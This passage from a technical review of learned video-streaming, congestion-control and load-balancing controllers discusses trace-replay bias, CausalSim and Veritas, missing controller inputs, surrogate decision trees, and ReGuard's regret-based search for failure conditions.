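|---|---|---|---|
| Video streaming | NetRL | Score 0.89 | 4.5% of decisions score below zero |
| | NetLLM | Score 0.72 | About 6% |
| Load balancing | NetRL | Job time 2.65 | 99th percentile of waiting time 27.4 |
| | Genet | Job time 3.02 | 33.8 |
| Congestion control | NetRL | Utility 0.36 | 99th percentile of round-trip time 2,462 ms |
| | BBR | Utility 0.21 | 2,074 ms |

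NetLLM is an earlier controller built on the same language model as NetRL, and BBR is a hand-written rule. NetRL had the best average on all three tasks, but in congestion control BBR had the shortest tail delays. BBR keeps queues short and leaves some capacity unused, so it suits an operator who cares more about delay than throughput. NetRL was first trained to imitate BBR, and after reinforcement training it had higher utility than BBR but longer tail delays.

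The video measure doesn't show how many sessions went badly. If 4.5% of decisions score below zero, they could be spread evenly, at about two per 48-chunk session, or nearly all of them could fall in a few sessions. A decision can also score below zero without a stall, because a sharp drop in quality lowers the score too.

Peng and colleagues repeat their tests with five seeds, but each seed changes the simulated network and leaves the trained controller the same. Readers can therefore learn little from the error bars about how a retrained controller would perform.

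### Where replay and service disagreed

Yan and colleagues checked whether an emulator could reproduce the results of their live trial. They followed the method of the Pensieve paper, using automated browsers to play a ten-minute clip over more than 15 hours of US broadband traces, with a fixed delay of 40 ms. In the emulator, nearly all the controllers fell along one trade-off between picture quality and stalls. Pensieve stalled the least, and plain MPC had the best picture.

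The order was different with real viewers. Robust MPC stalled less than Pensieve, and Fugu gave the best picture. Yan and colleagues also trained a version of Fugu entirely in the emulator and tested it with live viewers. It did far worse than the normal Fugu and worse than every other controller in that trial.

The traces may have come from the wrong networks, since their speeds were distributed very differently from those on Puffer. He and Liu's experiments show how much this can matter. They trained three controllers, Pensieve, Merina and PaMoE, on traces from five datasets. On new traces from the same datasets, all three beat robust MPC by almost the same margin, 0.210 to 0.222 points per chunk.

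The ranking changed on four other datasets. Of the five controllers compared, robust MPC scored highest on a 4G dataset and a Wi-Fi dataset. On a 5G dataset, an older hand-written controller called FDASH scored 4.03, robust MPC 3.81 and the best learned controller 1.58. A replay on the 5G data alone would have favoured FDASH, even though it had the worst score on the Wi-Fi dataset, -13.48 compared with 2.16 for robust MPC.

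Yan and colleagues retrained Pensieve on traces drawn at random from real Puffer sessions. From 2 January to 2 February 2020, they compared the new version with the original Pensieve, buffer-based control and Fugu, across 3.8 years of video in total. The new version did better than the original but still significantly worse than buffer-based control and Fugu, which suggests that unsuitable traces were not the whole problem on Puffer.

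Training on replayed traces can still work. Patel and colleagues' controller, Gelato, also learned from traces and did well with live viewers, especially when its training sampled rare kinds of trace more often. Random sampling may therefore have been part of the problem with the retrained Pensieve, which was also still trained to maximise bitrate.

### A recorded speed depends on the chunk size

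Even a trace from the right network can mislead, because download speed depends partly on how much data the controller requested. A new or idle connection starts slowly and speeds up as data arrives, so a small chunk may finish downloading before the connection reaches full speed.

In a simplified example, a link always has a capacity of 10 Mbps, and every download takes an extra 0.4 seconds to get going.

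| Chunk size | Real download time | Recorded speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 megabits | 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 s | 3.3 Mbps |
| 16 megabits | 1.6 + 0.4 = 2.0 s | 8.0 Mbps |

Suppose a cautious controller recorded the trace while fetching 2-megabit chunks. The trace then shows 3.3 Mbps throughout. An engineer replays it to a bolder controller that requests a 16-megabit chunk with 4 seconds in its buffer. The simulator predicts a download time of 16 / 3.3 = 4.8 seconds and a stall of 0.8 seconds. On the real link, the download would have taken 2 seconds with no stall.

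The error reverses if the bolder controller made the recording. A replay at 8 Mbps predicts that a 2-megabit chunk will arrive in 0.25 seconds, when it takes 0.6. If the buffer holds half a second of video, the simulator would miss a 0.1-second stall. In both cases, the replayed speeds also affect the new controller's later decisions, so the error can grow over a session.

*Veritas* (Bothra, Gao and colleagues, 2022) measured download speeds on an emulated link with a constant capacity of 18 Mbps. Small downloads were far slower than 18 Mbps, while large ones came close to it. The speed of medium-sized downloads varied a lot with how long the connection had been idle.

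In *CausalSim*, Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022) found the same kind of bias in Puffer's data. Random assignment should give each controller the same mix of connections. But the distribution of recorded speeds clearly differed between viewers with buffer-based control and viewers with a version of BOLA, so the controllers themselves must have caused the difference.

Learned predictors can inherit this bias. Controllers usually fetch large chunks on fast networks and small ones on slow networks, so their logs contain few large downloads on slow networks. Bothra and colleagues trained Fugu's predictor on such logs, then tested it on chunks chosen at random. For 10% of the chunks, it underestimated the download time by 5.8 seconds, and in the worst case by 35 seconds. Routine checks can easily miss such errors because a server records download times only for the versions it sent.

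### CausalSim and Veritas

CausalSim tries to separate the state of the network from the effect of the controller's choice. It treats the recorded speed as

$$m_t = F(a_t, u_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the chosen chunk and $u_t$ is a hidden quantity that describes the network at that moment. Ordinary replay assumes that $m_t$ doesn't depend on $a_t$.

Alomar and colleagues learn both the function and the hidden quantity from a randomised trial, using three neural networks. One estimates $u_t$ from the log, and another uses that estimate and the chosen chunk to predict what happens next. The third uses the estimate to predict which controller was running. This should be impossible, because random assignment gives every controller the same mix of network conditions. Training therefore favours estimates that reproduce the log but do not help the third network identify the controller. To simulate a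 new controller, CausalSim keeps the estimated $u_t$ and substitutes the new controller's choices.

Alomar and colleagues tested this on slow connections from more than ten months of Puffer data, with 230,000 streams and five controllers. They left out one controller's data at a time and predicted its stall rate from data on the other four. CausalSim's predictions were off by 2% to 28%, compared with 49% to 68% for ordinary replay. A standard neural network trained on the same logs was off by 29% to 187%, so machine learning alone doesn't remove the bias.

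Researchers then used CausalSim to improve a version of BOLA that had stalled 82% more than buffer-based control on Puffer. They simulated over 150 variants in two days and put one on the live site. Ordinary replay had predicted that this variant would stall 1.34 times as much as buffer-based control. With real viewers, it stalled about 0.7 times as much, so an engineer who trusted replay would have rejected the improvement.

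CausalSim requires data from a randomised trial, so an operator can use it to extend a trial but not to avoid one. It also misranked two versions of BOLA that had similar results. It assumes that the controller can't change the hidden state of the network, but this assumption fails when many streams with the same controller fill a shared link, as in the Netflix experiment. The tests covered overall stall rates, picture quality and buffer levels, so they don't show whether CausalSim can predict the worst 5% of sessions, where an error matters most for safety.

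Veritas estimates network capacity from logs and doesn't need a randomised trial. For each chunk, it uses the size, the start and end times, and the state of the connection when the download began. A formula based on how internet connections behave gives the speed that each possible capacity would have produced. A hidden Markov model, which assumes that capacity usually changes gradually, then finds sequences of capacities that fit the whole log. Bothra and colleagues draw five such sequences, replay the new controller on each and report a range of results. The sequences differ more where the original controller fetched only small chunks, because many capacities could have produced those downloads.

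In one test, Bothra and colleagues asked what would happen if a service added higher-quality versions of its videos. Ordinary replay predicted that the median session would spend 6.7% of its time stalled. The true figure and Veritas's prediction were both close to zero. The researchers knew the true figure because they created the sessions in an emulator from known traces. The test therefore shows that Veritas can recover network capacity replayed from a trace, which is easier than recovering the behaviour of a real network with competing traffic.

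### Recordings made at full load

Recording the trace by sending as much data as the link will carry avoids the problem of small chunks. *CellTwin* (2026) argues that this creates a different bias on mobile networks. A base station shares its capacity according to how much data is waiting for each phone. The recording program creates a large backlog, so the base station gives it higher priority than it would give a video player with less data waiting.

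Replaying such a trace gives the player more capacity than the live network would have assigned, so stalls could be rarer in the test than in service. Traces from cautious video players tend to have the opposite effect. *CellTwin* proposes replacing the fixed recording with an emulator that uses machine learning and detailed measurements from the live network.

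## Testing what the controller can see

Even on a perfect copy of the network, a controller acts only on the measurements in its state representation. Two situations can produce the same measurements but need different actions. A controller that always takes its most probable action then makes the same choice in both, which is wrong in at least one. More training can't fix this, because the measurements don't distinguish the two situations.

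### One input, two right answers

An invented example shows how this leads to rare, severe stalls. It uses the Starlink settings of Xie and colleagues, with six bitrates from 3 to 120 Mbps, 4-second chunks and a score that subtracts 40 points per second of stall. Two viewers each have 15 seconds of video in the buffer. Both completed their last eight downloads at 150 Mbps and chose the 120 Mbps bitrate for their last chunk. One viewer's link will stay at 150 Mbps, but the other's terminal is about to switch satellites, and its download speed will fall to 20 Mbps for the next half minute.

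| Bitrate of next chunk | Download, steady link | Score, steady link | Download, before the drop | Stall, before the drop | Score, before the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 Mbps | 3.2 s | 120 | 24 s | 9 s | -240 |
| 60 Mbps | 1.6 s | 0 | 12 s | 0 s | 0 |
| 30 Mbps | 0.8 s | -60 | 6 s | 0 s | -60 |

The best bitrate is 120 Mbps for the viewer on the steady link and 60 Mbps for the viewer about to face the drop. But if both have the same number of chunks left, all of Pensieve's inputs are identical, so it requests the same bitrate for both.

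Training favours the bitrate with the higher average score. If a share $p$ of such moments come just before a drop, requesting 120 Mbps scores

$$120(1-p) - 240p = 120 - 360p$$

on average, and requesting 60 Mbps scores 0. The controller therefore learns to request 120 Mbps unless more than a third of these moments precede a drop. (This counts only the next chunk. Looking further ahead would move the threshold, but it wouldn't tell the two viewers apart.)

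Suppose 1% of requests for 120 Mbps precede a drop, and each of those freezes the picture for 9 seconds. Requesting 120 Mbps then averages 116.4 points. A new input that revealed the coming drop would prevent all these freezes but raise the average by only 2%, to 118.8. An engineer who judged the input by the average score could easily leave it out.

A training penalty for long stalls is a poor substitute for the missing input. It could teach the controller to request 60 Mbps at all these moments, which would prevent the freezes but give 99 viewers in 100 a worse picture for no benefit.

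Real handovers are a less reliable sign of a drop in speed than the one in the example. On the Starlink test traces, terminals switched satellites about every 17 to 20 seconds. Roughly one 4-second interval in five therefore contained a handover, and most of these probably did little harm. A controller that lowered the bitrate before every handover would lower it far too often. StarNet-MPC's forecasts already used satellite information, yet more than a fifth of its sessions stalled for over 10 seconds. The controller needs an input that predicts the drop in speed, and the time of the next handover only partly predicts it.

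Engineers can use service logs to find inputs the controller lacks. They can collect moments when the controller received nearly the same measurements and compare what happened next. If the next download was sometimes quick and sometimes very slow, and a quantity outside the state representation separates the two cases, that quantity is a good candidate for a new input.

### Fugu's ablations

An ablation removes or changes one part of a system and measures how much worse the system becomes. Yan and colleagues did this for Fugu's predictor, the neural network that estimates how long a chunk will take to arrive.

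Removing any of the inputs increased the average squared error of the controller's predictions. The most helpful statistics from the server's network connection were the round-trip time, the amount of data the server is allowed to have in transit, and the number of packets sent but not yet acknowledged. A version that predicted network speed without considering chunk size was also much less accurate, as would be expected, since small downloads often finish before the connection reaches full speed.

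The connection statistics are particularly useful at the start of a visit. No chunk has arrived yet, so a controller that relies on past downloads receives the same input whether the viewer's link is fast or slow. The server has connection statistics as soon as the browser connects, and Fugu used them to start with better picture quality than the other four controllers. A player that chooses bitrates in the browser can't normally read these statistics because they are on the server.

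Yan and colleagues then tested two simplified versions of the predictor on live viewers. The single-guess version had a stall ratio five times as high as the full predictor's, and a version that replaced the neural network with a linear formula had one 2.5 times as high.

The smaller effect has better support, because the linear version ran for 448 days of video and the single-guess version for only 39. If intervals shrink with the square root of the amount of data, the main trial's intervals imply roughly ±19% to ±30% for 448 days and ±60% to ±100% for 39. The linear predictor almost certainly caused many more stalls. The single guess probably did too, but the true factor could be far from five. These intervals are rough estimates because the paper reports both ratios without the underlying data.

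The ablations show that Fugu predicts less accurately without some of its inputs, and that a worse predictor can cause many more stalls. They don't show how many stalls each input prevents, because neither live test removed an input.

### Why average prediction error is the wrong test

A forecast with a smaller average error can cause more stalls. Suppose a link runs at 150 Mbps for nine chunks and at 20 Mbps for the tenth. An optimistic forecast always predicts 150 Mbps, so it is right nine times and its average error is 13 Mbps. A cautious forecast that is always 20% too low predicts 120 Mbps for the fast chunks and 16 Mbps for the slow one, so its average error is 27.4 Mbps.

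A simple controller requests each chunk at the highest bitrate that it expects to download before a 10-second buffer runs out. It requests 120 Mbps for the nine fast chunks with either forecast. For the tenth, it requests 120 Mbps again with the optimistic forecast, so the download takes 24 seconds and the picture freezes for 14 seconds. With the cautious forecast, it requests 30 Mbps and the chunk arrives in 6 seconds. The cautious forecast prevents the freeze even though its average error is more than twice that of the optimistic forecast.

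The harm also depends on the buffer. With 30 seconds of video in reserve, the viewer would not have noticed the optimistic forecast's mistake. Xie and colleagues therefore argue that engineers should judge a forecast by the decisions it leads to.

One study compared four forecasts of Starlink capacity while keeping the trained controller and the runtime guard the same. The guard lowers a requested bitrate if, according to the forecast, the chunk won't arrive in time. One forecast was a point forecast, a single best estimate of capacity, and the other three were deliberately cautious lower bounds.

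| Forecast | Slow samples with capacity overestimated | Decisions that allowed too high a bitrate | Mean stall in the worst 5% of sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarNet, point forecast | 75.5% | 26.6% | 26.2 s |
| XGBoost, lower bound | 73.6% | 21.4% | 25.0 s |
| StarNet, lower bound | 70.3% | 21.6% | 24.2 s |
| BG-CFQS, lower bound | 69.3% | 20.5% | 22.7 s |

The slow samples are the 30% with the lowest real capacity. A bitrate counts as too high if its actual download time would have exceeded the playback time left in the buffer minus a safety margin.

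Even BG-CFQS, the best of the lower bounds, overestimated capacity in 69.3% of the slow samples. This is partly because Xie and colleagues selected samples where capacity turned out low, which is also where forecasts tend to be too high. But the slow samples were the slowest 30%, so real capacity fell below this "lower bound" in at least about 21% of all samples, and an operator can't rely on it as a guaranteed minimum.

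The choice of forecast seemed to affect the worst 5% of sessions, although the average scores for all four forecasts were within 12 points of each other. Without the guard, the average stall in those worst sessions was 30.1 seconds. The guard reduced it by 4.0 seconds with the point forecast and by 7.5 seconds with BG-CFQS. With so few sessions in this group, however, the 3.5-second difference could be due to chance.

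### Hidden changes in the environment

The controller may also lack information about the environment as a whole, such as who is using the service or how busy it is. Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2022) call these conditions the workload in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems*. For the same observed state, a different workload can change the consequences of an action and therefore which action is best.

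The main example is a simulated web service in which a proxy passes requests to ten servers. One job in ten takes ten times as long as it should. If an answer is late, the proxy can send a duplicate request to another server and use whichever answer arrives first. Every half second, the controller sets how long the proxy waits before sending a duplicate, from 3 to 300 milliseconds, or turns duplicates off. A short wait shortens the delay from slow jobs but creates extra work, so a setting that helps under one workload can cause congestion under another.

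Hamadanian and colleagues switched between three workloads from a production service while the controller was still learning. An obvious remedy is to add inputs that identify the workload, here the job arrival rate and job sizes. When the workloads alternated quickly, a single neural network with these inputs did as well as separate networks for each workload.

When each workload lasted as long as it takes to train a network from scratch, the single network did significantly worse than the separate ones, even with the extra inputs. The extra inputs barely change over that long a period, so the network can't learn how its actions should depend on them. It also gradually loses what it learned under the previous workload, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The comparison used the 95th percentile of response times, so it is evidence about slow responses as well as typical ones.

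A new input is therefore useful only if it varies enough during training. Training a controller offline on a shuffled mixture of traces helps, because it is closer to the case where workloads alternate quickly. But if only a handful of the traces come from satellite links, an input about handovers may help very little.

The same paper applies the idea to video, with five groups of simulated users whose connections differ in average speed and stability. Using a separate network for each group scored better on average than buffer-based control, but using a single network for all groups did not. This result is weaker evidence for a real service because the bandwidth data are synthetic and each group's average score doesn't show what happened in its worst sessions.

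### Inputs proposed by language models

Researchers have usually chosen a controller's inputs by hand. *Designing Network Algorithms via Large Language Models* (He, Gottipati and colleagues, 2024) presents NADA, a system intended to automate this choice. NADA gives a language model the code that prepares Pensieve's inputs and prompts it to write alternative versions.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each produced 3,000 versions. NADA first discarded code that failed to run. It then fed random numbers to the rest and rejected any version that produced values above 100, because very large inputs interfere with training. About 27% of GPT-3.5's versions and 50% of GPT-4's passed both checks. NADA started training controllers with the versions that passed and used early results to stop training the unpromising ones.

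The language models suggested inputs such as the variance of recent bitrates, a moving average of throughput, a throughput forecast from linear regression, and a smoothed trend in the buffer level. The scores below are average rewards in simulation for the best of GPT-4's designs.

| Network | Original Pensieve | Best GPT-4 design | Gain | Test traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US broadband | 1.070 | 1.090 | 1.9% | 290 |
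| Starlink | 0.308 | 0.482 | 56.3% | 12 |
| 4G | 11.705 | 14.973 | 27.9% | 121 |
| 5G | 27.848 | 28.636 | 2.8% | 119 |

The best designs also beat the original when a real browser played video through an emulator on the Starlink, 4G and 5G traces. He and colleagues skipped this test for the broadband traces because the gain in simulation was not statistically significant.

The largest gain is on Starlink, which has the least data. The 12 test traces last 48 minutes in total, and He and colleagues cut their speeds to an eighth to imitate peak hours. They also appear to have chosen the best designs by their scores on the test traces, which would exaggerate the gains. Among 1,500 equally good designs whose scores varied only by chance, the best would typically score more than three standard deviations above the average. He and colleagues took the median of five training runs, which reduces chance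 variation between runs, but a design can still happen to suit these 12 traces. A fair estimate of the gain would need traces that were not used to choose the designs.

All these scores are averages over the traces, so they don't show whether the new inputs prevented long stalls or mainly improved picture quality. It is unclear whether anyone has since tested machine-proposed inputs on the worst sessions.

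Most of the proposed inputs are calculated from measurements that Pensieve already had. They can make a pattern easier to learn, but they can't distinguish two situations that produce identical measurements. The buffer trend is different because it uses earlier buffer levels, which He and colleagues say the original design did not include. None of the inputs listed above would distinguish the two satellite viewers, because that would take a new source of information.

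### Which inputs drive the decisions

Engineers can also examine how a trained controller uses its inputs. One way is to build a surrogate, a simpler, readable model that imitates the controller's decisions. *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (2019) presents Metis, a tool that turns Pensieve into a decision tree. At each branch, the tree compares one input with a threshold, and the end of the path gives the bitrate.

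The full tree had up to 1,000 end points, and reducing it to 200 lowered performance by less than 0.6%. The tree's top two layers split on the bitrate of the last chunk, and later layers used the buffer level, throughput and download time. The researchers then changed Pensieve's network so that the last bitrate fed directly into its output layer. After retraining, the average score on test traces was 5.1% higher.

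The result suggests that Pensieve relies heavily on its previous choice. This makes sense because the score penalises changes in quality, and the last bitrate partly reflects how fast the connection has been. But the same reliance could be harmful just before a sudden drop in connection speed, when the last bitrate is high and the controller should choose a lower one. A 5.1% gain in the average doesn't show whether strengthening that reliance improved or worsened performance at such moments.

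Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, also convert trained models into decision trees. Their tool, Trustee, produces a report alongside the tree to help engineers find shortcuts (rules that work in training for the wrong reason), misleading correlations, and poor behaviour on data unlike the training set. Most of Trustee's published examples concern network security, such as detecting intrusions, but they also include Pensieve and a comparison with Metis.

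An input can lose its meaning in deployment. Pensieve, for example, takes the number of remaining video chunks as an input. Its training videos have a fixed end, but live television does not, so Yan and colleagues had to modify Pensieve for Puffer to keep it from acting as if the video would end before the viewer left.

In *SIA*, Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) used a more recent tool to study a controller based on Pensieve and found that the number of remaining chunks can matter a great deal. For most of a session, the last bitrate had the strongest influence on the controller's decisions, in line with the Metis result. Over the final fifth, the influence of the number of remaining chunks tripled and became the largest. The researchers attribute this to the shorter time left for stalls, which lets the controller take more risks to improve the picture.

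### How SIA found a misread input

SIA is designed for controllers that receive forecasts as well as past measurements. It converts each input into a short description, such as "throughput has risen to a high level and will probably fall", and records which actions the controller takes after each one. It then calculates the mutual information between an input $k$ and the action $a$:

$$I(k;a) = \sum_{s} p(s) \sum_{a} p(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{p(a \mid s)}{p(a)}$$

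where $s$ runs over the possible descriptions of the input, $p(s)$ is how often each one occurs in the records, $p(a \mid s)$ is how often the controller then takes action $a$, and $p(a)$ is how often it takes that action overall. The result is zero if the input and the action are unrelated. It grows as knowing the input makes the action easier to predict.

Jabbari and colleagues used this to examine a version of Pensieve with added bandwidth forecasts. The controller received two lists of eight numbers. The bandwidth list contained three past values, the current one and four forecasts, while the throughput list contained seven past measurements and the current one.

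Among the bandwidth values, the forecasts for one and two steps ahead were most closely related to the controller's action. Among the throughput values, the measurement from two steps earlier was most closely related, although one would expect the latest measurement to be more useful. The bandwidth forecast for two steps ahead and the throughput measurement from two steps earlier are both sixth in their lists. Jabbari and colleagues infer that the controller wrongly applied a pattern it had learned from the bandwidth list to the throughput list.

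They redesigned the inputs so that bandwidth, throughput and delay all had seven past values, one current value and four forecasts.

| Controller | Average bitrate, compared with no forecasts | Average reward, compared with no forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth forecasts only | +1.8% | +1.7% |
| Redesigned inputs | +9.0% | +3.4% |

The improvement may not come from the alignment alone. The redesigned controller also received forecasts of throughput and delay, which the earlier one lacked, and used a different forecasting model. A cleaner ablation would have kept the same forecasts and changed only the layout of the lists.

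The redesigned controller raised bitrate by 9% but the reward by only 3.4%, which suggests the redesign may have a drawback. If the reward counts bitrate linearly, as Pensieve's most common score does, a 9% rise in bitrate should raise the reward by at least 9% unless the penalties grow too. In that case, the redesigned controller must have lost more points to stalls, changes in quality or both. An operator would want to know which penalties grew, and how the extra losses were distributed across sessions, before treating the redesign as an improvement.

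### Why surrogates may be wrong about rare failures

A surrogate can be accurate overall and still be wrong about the decisions that cause severe stalls. Suppose 1% of 48-chunk sessions stall badly, each because of three poor decisions. Those decisions are about 0.06% of the total. A surrogate decision tree could fail to reproduce all of them and still match the controller's choices 99.9% of the time.

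The way engineers build surrogate trees makes them more likely to misrepresent the controller in rare situations. A tree learns from recorded decisions, which include few examples of these situations. Shortening the tree tends to remove branches that add little to overall accuracy, often including those for rare situations. Facebook's experience supports this concern. When it replaced its neural network with a simple formula, the worst stall rates rose far more than the average.

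SIA has related limits. Its records are sparse at first, so Jabbari and colleagues recommend filling them from existing traces before relying on the explanations. By default, it also sorts each measurement into five levels. The lowest covers the bottom 20% of values, so a moderately slow connection and one that has almost failed can get the same description. Finally, SIA keeps separate records for each measurement, but a stall usually depends on a combination, such as a low buffer and a large chunk.

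These tools are still useful. SIA was well suited to finding the misread throughput list, which affected ordinary decisions. For rare failures, engineers can check how often the surrogate agrees with the controller in the decisions just before long stalls, and report that figure separately from overall agreement. They can also add more of these decisions to the surrogate's training data. Mathematical proofs about whole ranges of inputs avoid the problem when they apply directly to the original network.

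*Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* proposes another solution: deploying the decision tree in place of the network. Engineers can then read the rules that choose the bitrate, and the explanation is correct even where the tree and the network differ. But the tree is a new controller, and a loss of less than 0.6% in average performance doesn't establish that its worst sessions are as good as the network's.

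## Searching for conditions that make the controller fail

Ordinary records contain few of the decisions that lead to severe stalls. Engineers can produce more such decisions by running the controller in a simulator or emulator and searching for network conditions that make it perform badly. A search can find a serious failure within hours, but engineers have to calculate separately how often viewers will encounter those conditions.

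### Why random tests waste effort

The simplest search generates conditions at random. Suppose a program picks one of ten network speeds at random for each of a video's 48 chunks, and the controller fails only if the speed stays at the lowest level for five chunks in a row. About one random trace in 2,500 contains such a run. If the failure also requires the top speed for the five chunks before the drop, the share falls to about one in 256 million. Most random tests therefore never trigger the failure.

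A guided search uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next ones. A genetic algorithm, for example, keeps the traces on which the controller did worst, combines parts of them and makes small random changes. This works if near-failures score worse than ordinary runs. If a trace with four slow chunks gives the same result as a trace with none, the search has no basis for choosing between them.

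A guided search can have only a modest advantage over random testing. In *AdvNet*, Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues (2026) gave a genetic algorithm and a random generator an hour each to find bad conditions for five hand-written congestion controllers. The conditions the genetic algorithm found were 23% more damaging on average.

### Regret instead of a low score

A search also needs a measure of failure. A low score is a poor measure because a program that minimises the score can reduce the link's capacity to almost nothing, and no controller can stream video over such a link.

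Regret avoids much of this problem by comparing the controller with the best alternative under the same conditions. Let $J(\pi; e)$ be the expected total reward of controller $\pi$ in scenario $e$, where a scenario is a full sequence of network conditions. If $\Pi$ is a set of reference controllers, the regret of $\pi$ is

$$R(e) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi} J(\pi'; e) - J(\pi; e).$$

In an invented example, two scenarios each last ten 4-second chunks and start with 4 seconds of video in the buffer. The example uses the linear score that subtracts 4.3 points per second of stall. Every controller keeps to one bitrate, so the penalty for bitrate changes is zero.

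| Link speed | Controller under test | Best reference | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 Mbps | 300 kbps, 80 s of stall, score -341 | 300 kbps, 80 s of stall, score -341 | 0 |
| 1 Mbps | 2,850 kbps, 74 s of stall, score -290 | 750 kbps, no stall, score 7.5 | 297 |

At 0.1 Mbps, even the smallest version of a video chunk takes 12 seconds to download and plays for only 4 seconds. The controller scores -341, but it made the best choice available. At 1 Mbps it scores higher, but its bitrate choices cause all 74 seconds of stalling. A search for the lowest score would return the 0.1 Mbps scenario, which gives engineers nothing to fix, while a search for the highest regret (the gap between the controller's score and the best achievable score) would return the 1 Mbps scenario.

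### How ReGuard searches

Hè and colleagues built ReGuard to search for high-regret scenarios and turn what it finds into rules that correct the controller during deployment. They tested it on three learned controllers: Pensieve for video, Sage for congestion control, and Park, a load balancer trained in the simulator of the same name.

The operator first defines the allowed set of scenarios, $\mathcal{E}$, which might cap the link's bandwidth, the share of lost packets or how fast conditions can change. These limits are meant to keep the search within conditions that the service could encounter.

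The outer search then uses a second learned controller as an adversary. At each step, the adversary observes the state the tested controller has reached, chooses the next network conditions and receives the regret as its reward. Over many runs, it learns which sequences of conditions produce the most regret. The tested controller stays fixed throughout.

To calculate the regret, ReGuard also runs a portfolio of reference controllers under the same conditions and takes the best result.

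| Tested controller | What the search changes | References |
|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | Bandwidth for each chunk | A planner that knows the bandwidth for the next few chunks |
| Sage | Bandwidth, packet loss and delay | BBR, Cubic and NewReno |
| Park | Time between jobs and job size | Least Completion Time, Join Shortest Queue and Choose Fastest Server |

(The paper names a somewhat different portfolio for Pensieve and Park in one passage. The list here follows its summary table and appendix.)

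Each controller needs its own copy of the system because its earlier choices affect its later results. For Sage, ReGuard runs four emulators in parallel and applies every change in the link to all of them at the same time. If the emulators fall out of sync, it discards the step. For Park, it copies the simulator's state and runs each reference forward from that state.

The planner for Pensieve compares bitrate sequences as MPC does, but uses the real bandwidth instead of a forecast. With six bitrates and a window of five chunks, for example, it has 7,776 sequences to try, compared with about $2 \times 10^{37}$ for a whole 48-chunk video.

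### What the theorem guarantees

Hè and colleagues prove a limit on how far the scenario that ReGuard returns, $\tilde{e}$, can be from the true worst case, $e^*$:

$$R(\tilde{e}) \ge R(e^*) - \varepsilon - \delta(e^*).$$

The outer search's error, $\varepsilon$, is how much more regret a perfect search would have found using the same references. The references' error in the worst scenario, $\delta(e^*)$, is how much better the best controller in $\Pi$ would have done there than the reference that ReGuard used.

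For the proof, let $\hat{R}$ be regret measured against the references that ReGuard runs. None of these references can outperform the best controller in $\Pi$, so the true regret in the returned scenario is at least $\hat{R}(\tilde{e})$. By the definition of $\varepsilon$, $\hat{R}(\tilde{e})$ is at least $\hat{R}(e^*) - \varepsilon$. Finally, $\hat{R}(e^*)$ is at most $\delta(e^*)$ below the true worst regret.

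If ReGuard measures a regret of 30 points and its two errors are at most 5 and 10 points, the worst regret in the allowed set is between 30 and 45 points.

In practice, nobody knows the two errors. A search based on reinforcement learning may stop far from the worst case, and Hè and colleagues acknowledge that they do not prove otherwise. The measured 30 points would still be good evidence that the controller can lose that much, but the upper limit of 45 would be unsupported. If ReGuard found only small gaps, the controller might be robust or the search might have been poor.

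The meaning of $\delta$ also depends on what $\Pi$ contains. If $\Pi$ contains only three hand-written rules and ReGuard runs all three, $\delta$ is zero, but the regret is only the gap to the best of those rules. If $\Pi$ contains every possible controller, $\delta$ could be large. In both cases, the search is likely to miss conditions in which the learned controller and all the references fail together, even if a better design could handle them.

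### The failures ReGuard found

The table gives the average gap on each method's scenarios, with ordinary test conditions for comparison.

| Controller | Ordinary conditions | Next-best search | ReGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve (points) | about 12 | about 10,000 (random) | about 69,000 |
| Sage | 1.7% | 40.7% (random) | 63.8% |
| Park | 0.3% | 7.1% (Gilad et al.) | 43.5% |

These figures come from the detailed results in the appendix because the paper's summaries differ. The appendix gives Pensieve's gaps as average logarithms, converted here to points assuming they are base 10, which fits the reported ratios. The paper also gives Park's gap as 33.5%, but that is the starting point of a separate experiment on repeated correction. The paper states ReGuard's advantage over the next-best search as up to 6 times in some places and up to 7 in others. The appendix figures give 7.0 times for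 Pensieve, 1.6 for Sage and 6.2 for Park.

The paper also says that all three controllers lost 43% to 64% of the achievable performance, but the appendix gives percentages only for Sage and Park. Park's largest gap was 204%, so its percentages can't be shares of achievable performance lost. They probably measure how much longer jobs took than under the reference.

On a fast link with occasional packet loss, Sage's throughput was 94% lower than BBR's. BBR used nearly all the link's capacity, while Sage treated each loss as a sign of congestion and slowed down sharply. The 94% figure is for throughput alone in one scenario. Sage's score also rewards low delay, which a nearly idle sender achieves easily. If BBR filled the link without delay or loss, it would score 0.85, and a sender with 6% of its throughput would score about 0.29. That score is 66% lower, which is close to the average reduction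 in the table.

Sage was also slow to recover from sudden drops in bandwidth. When a link fell from 150 to 5 Mbps, Sage cut its congestion window (the amount of data it allows in transit) from 261 packets to 11. It took more than 9 seconds to return to half its earlier window, while BBR took 0.05 seconds.

Park's failure is the easiest to recognise as a mistake. In one stretch of 107 decisions, short bursts of large jobs interrupted a stream of small ones. Park sent 97% of the smallest jobs to slow servers, although fast servers were idle for most of that time. Under the same workload, Least Completion Time sent 81% of those jobs to fast servers.

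Across ReGuard's scenarios, Park sent 76% of all jobs to one slow server, compared with 6% under normal workloads. At least one fast server was idle at 98% of decisions. The cluster had plenty of capacity, so a simple rule could have avoided the delays.

When bandwidth stayed very low, Pensieve kept requesting bitrates that the link couldn't carry. It chose a higher bitrate than the planner in 21% of decisions, and in those it averaged 1,073 kbps, compared with the planner's 309 kbps. It did this even after several slow downloads in a row, so its inputs often already contained the information it needed.

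The size of Pensieve's gap is much less meaningful. In the most extreme decision, Pensieve requested 4,300 kbps on a link running at 0.001 Mbps, so the chunk would take 17,200 seconds, or nearly five hours, to download. The planner's choice of 300 kbps would take 20 minutes, and no viewer would wait for either chunk. At 4.3 points per second, the two choices differ by about 68,800 points, so a single such decision could account for the whole average gap.

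Regret therefore doesn't exclude outages by itself, because a score that subtracts points for every second of stall can differ enormously between two useless results. The allowed set has to exclude links with outages. With a minimum bandwidth of 0.2 Mbps, the limit Mao and colleagues used to select traces for Pensieve, the same mistake with an empty buffer would lower the score by about 340 points.

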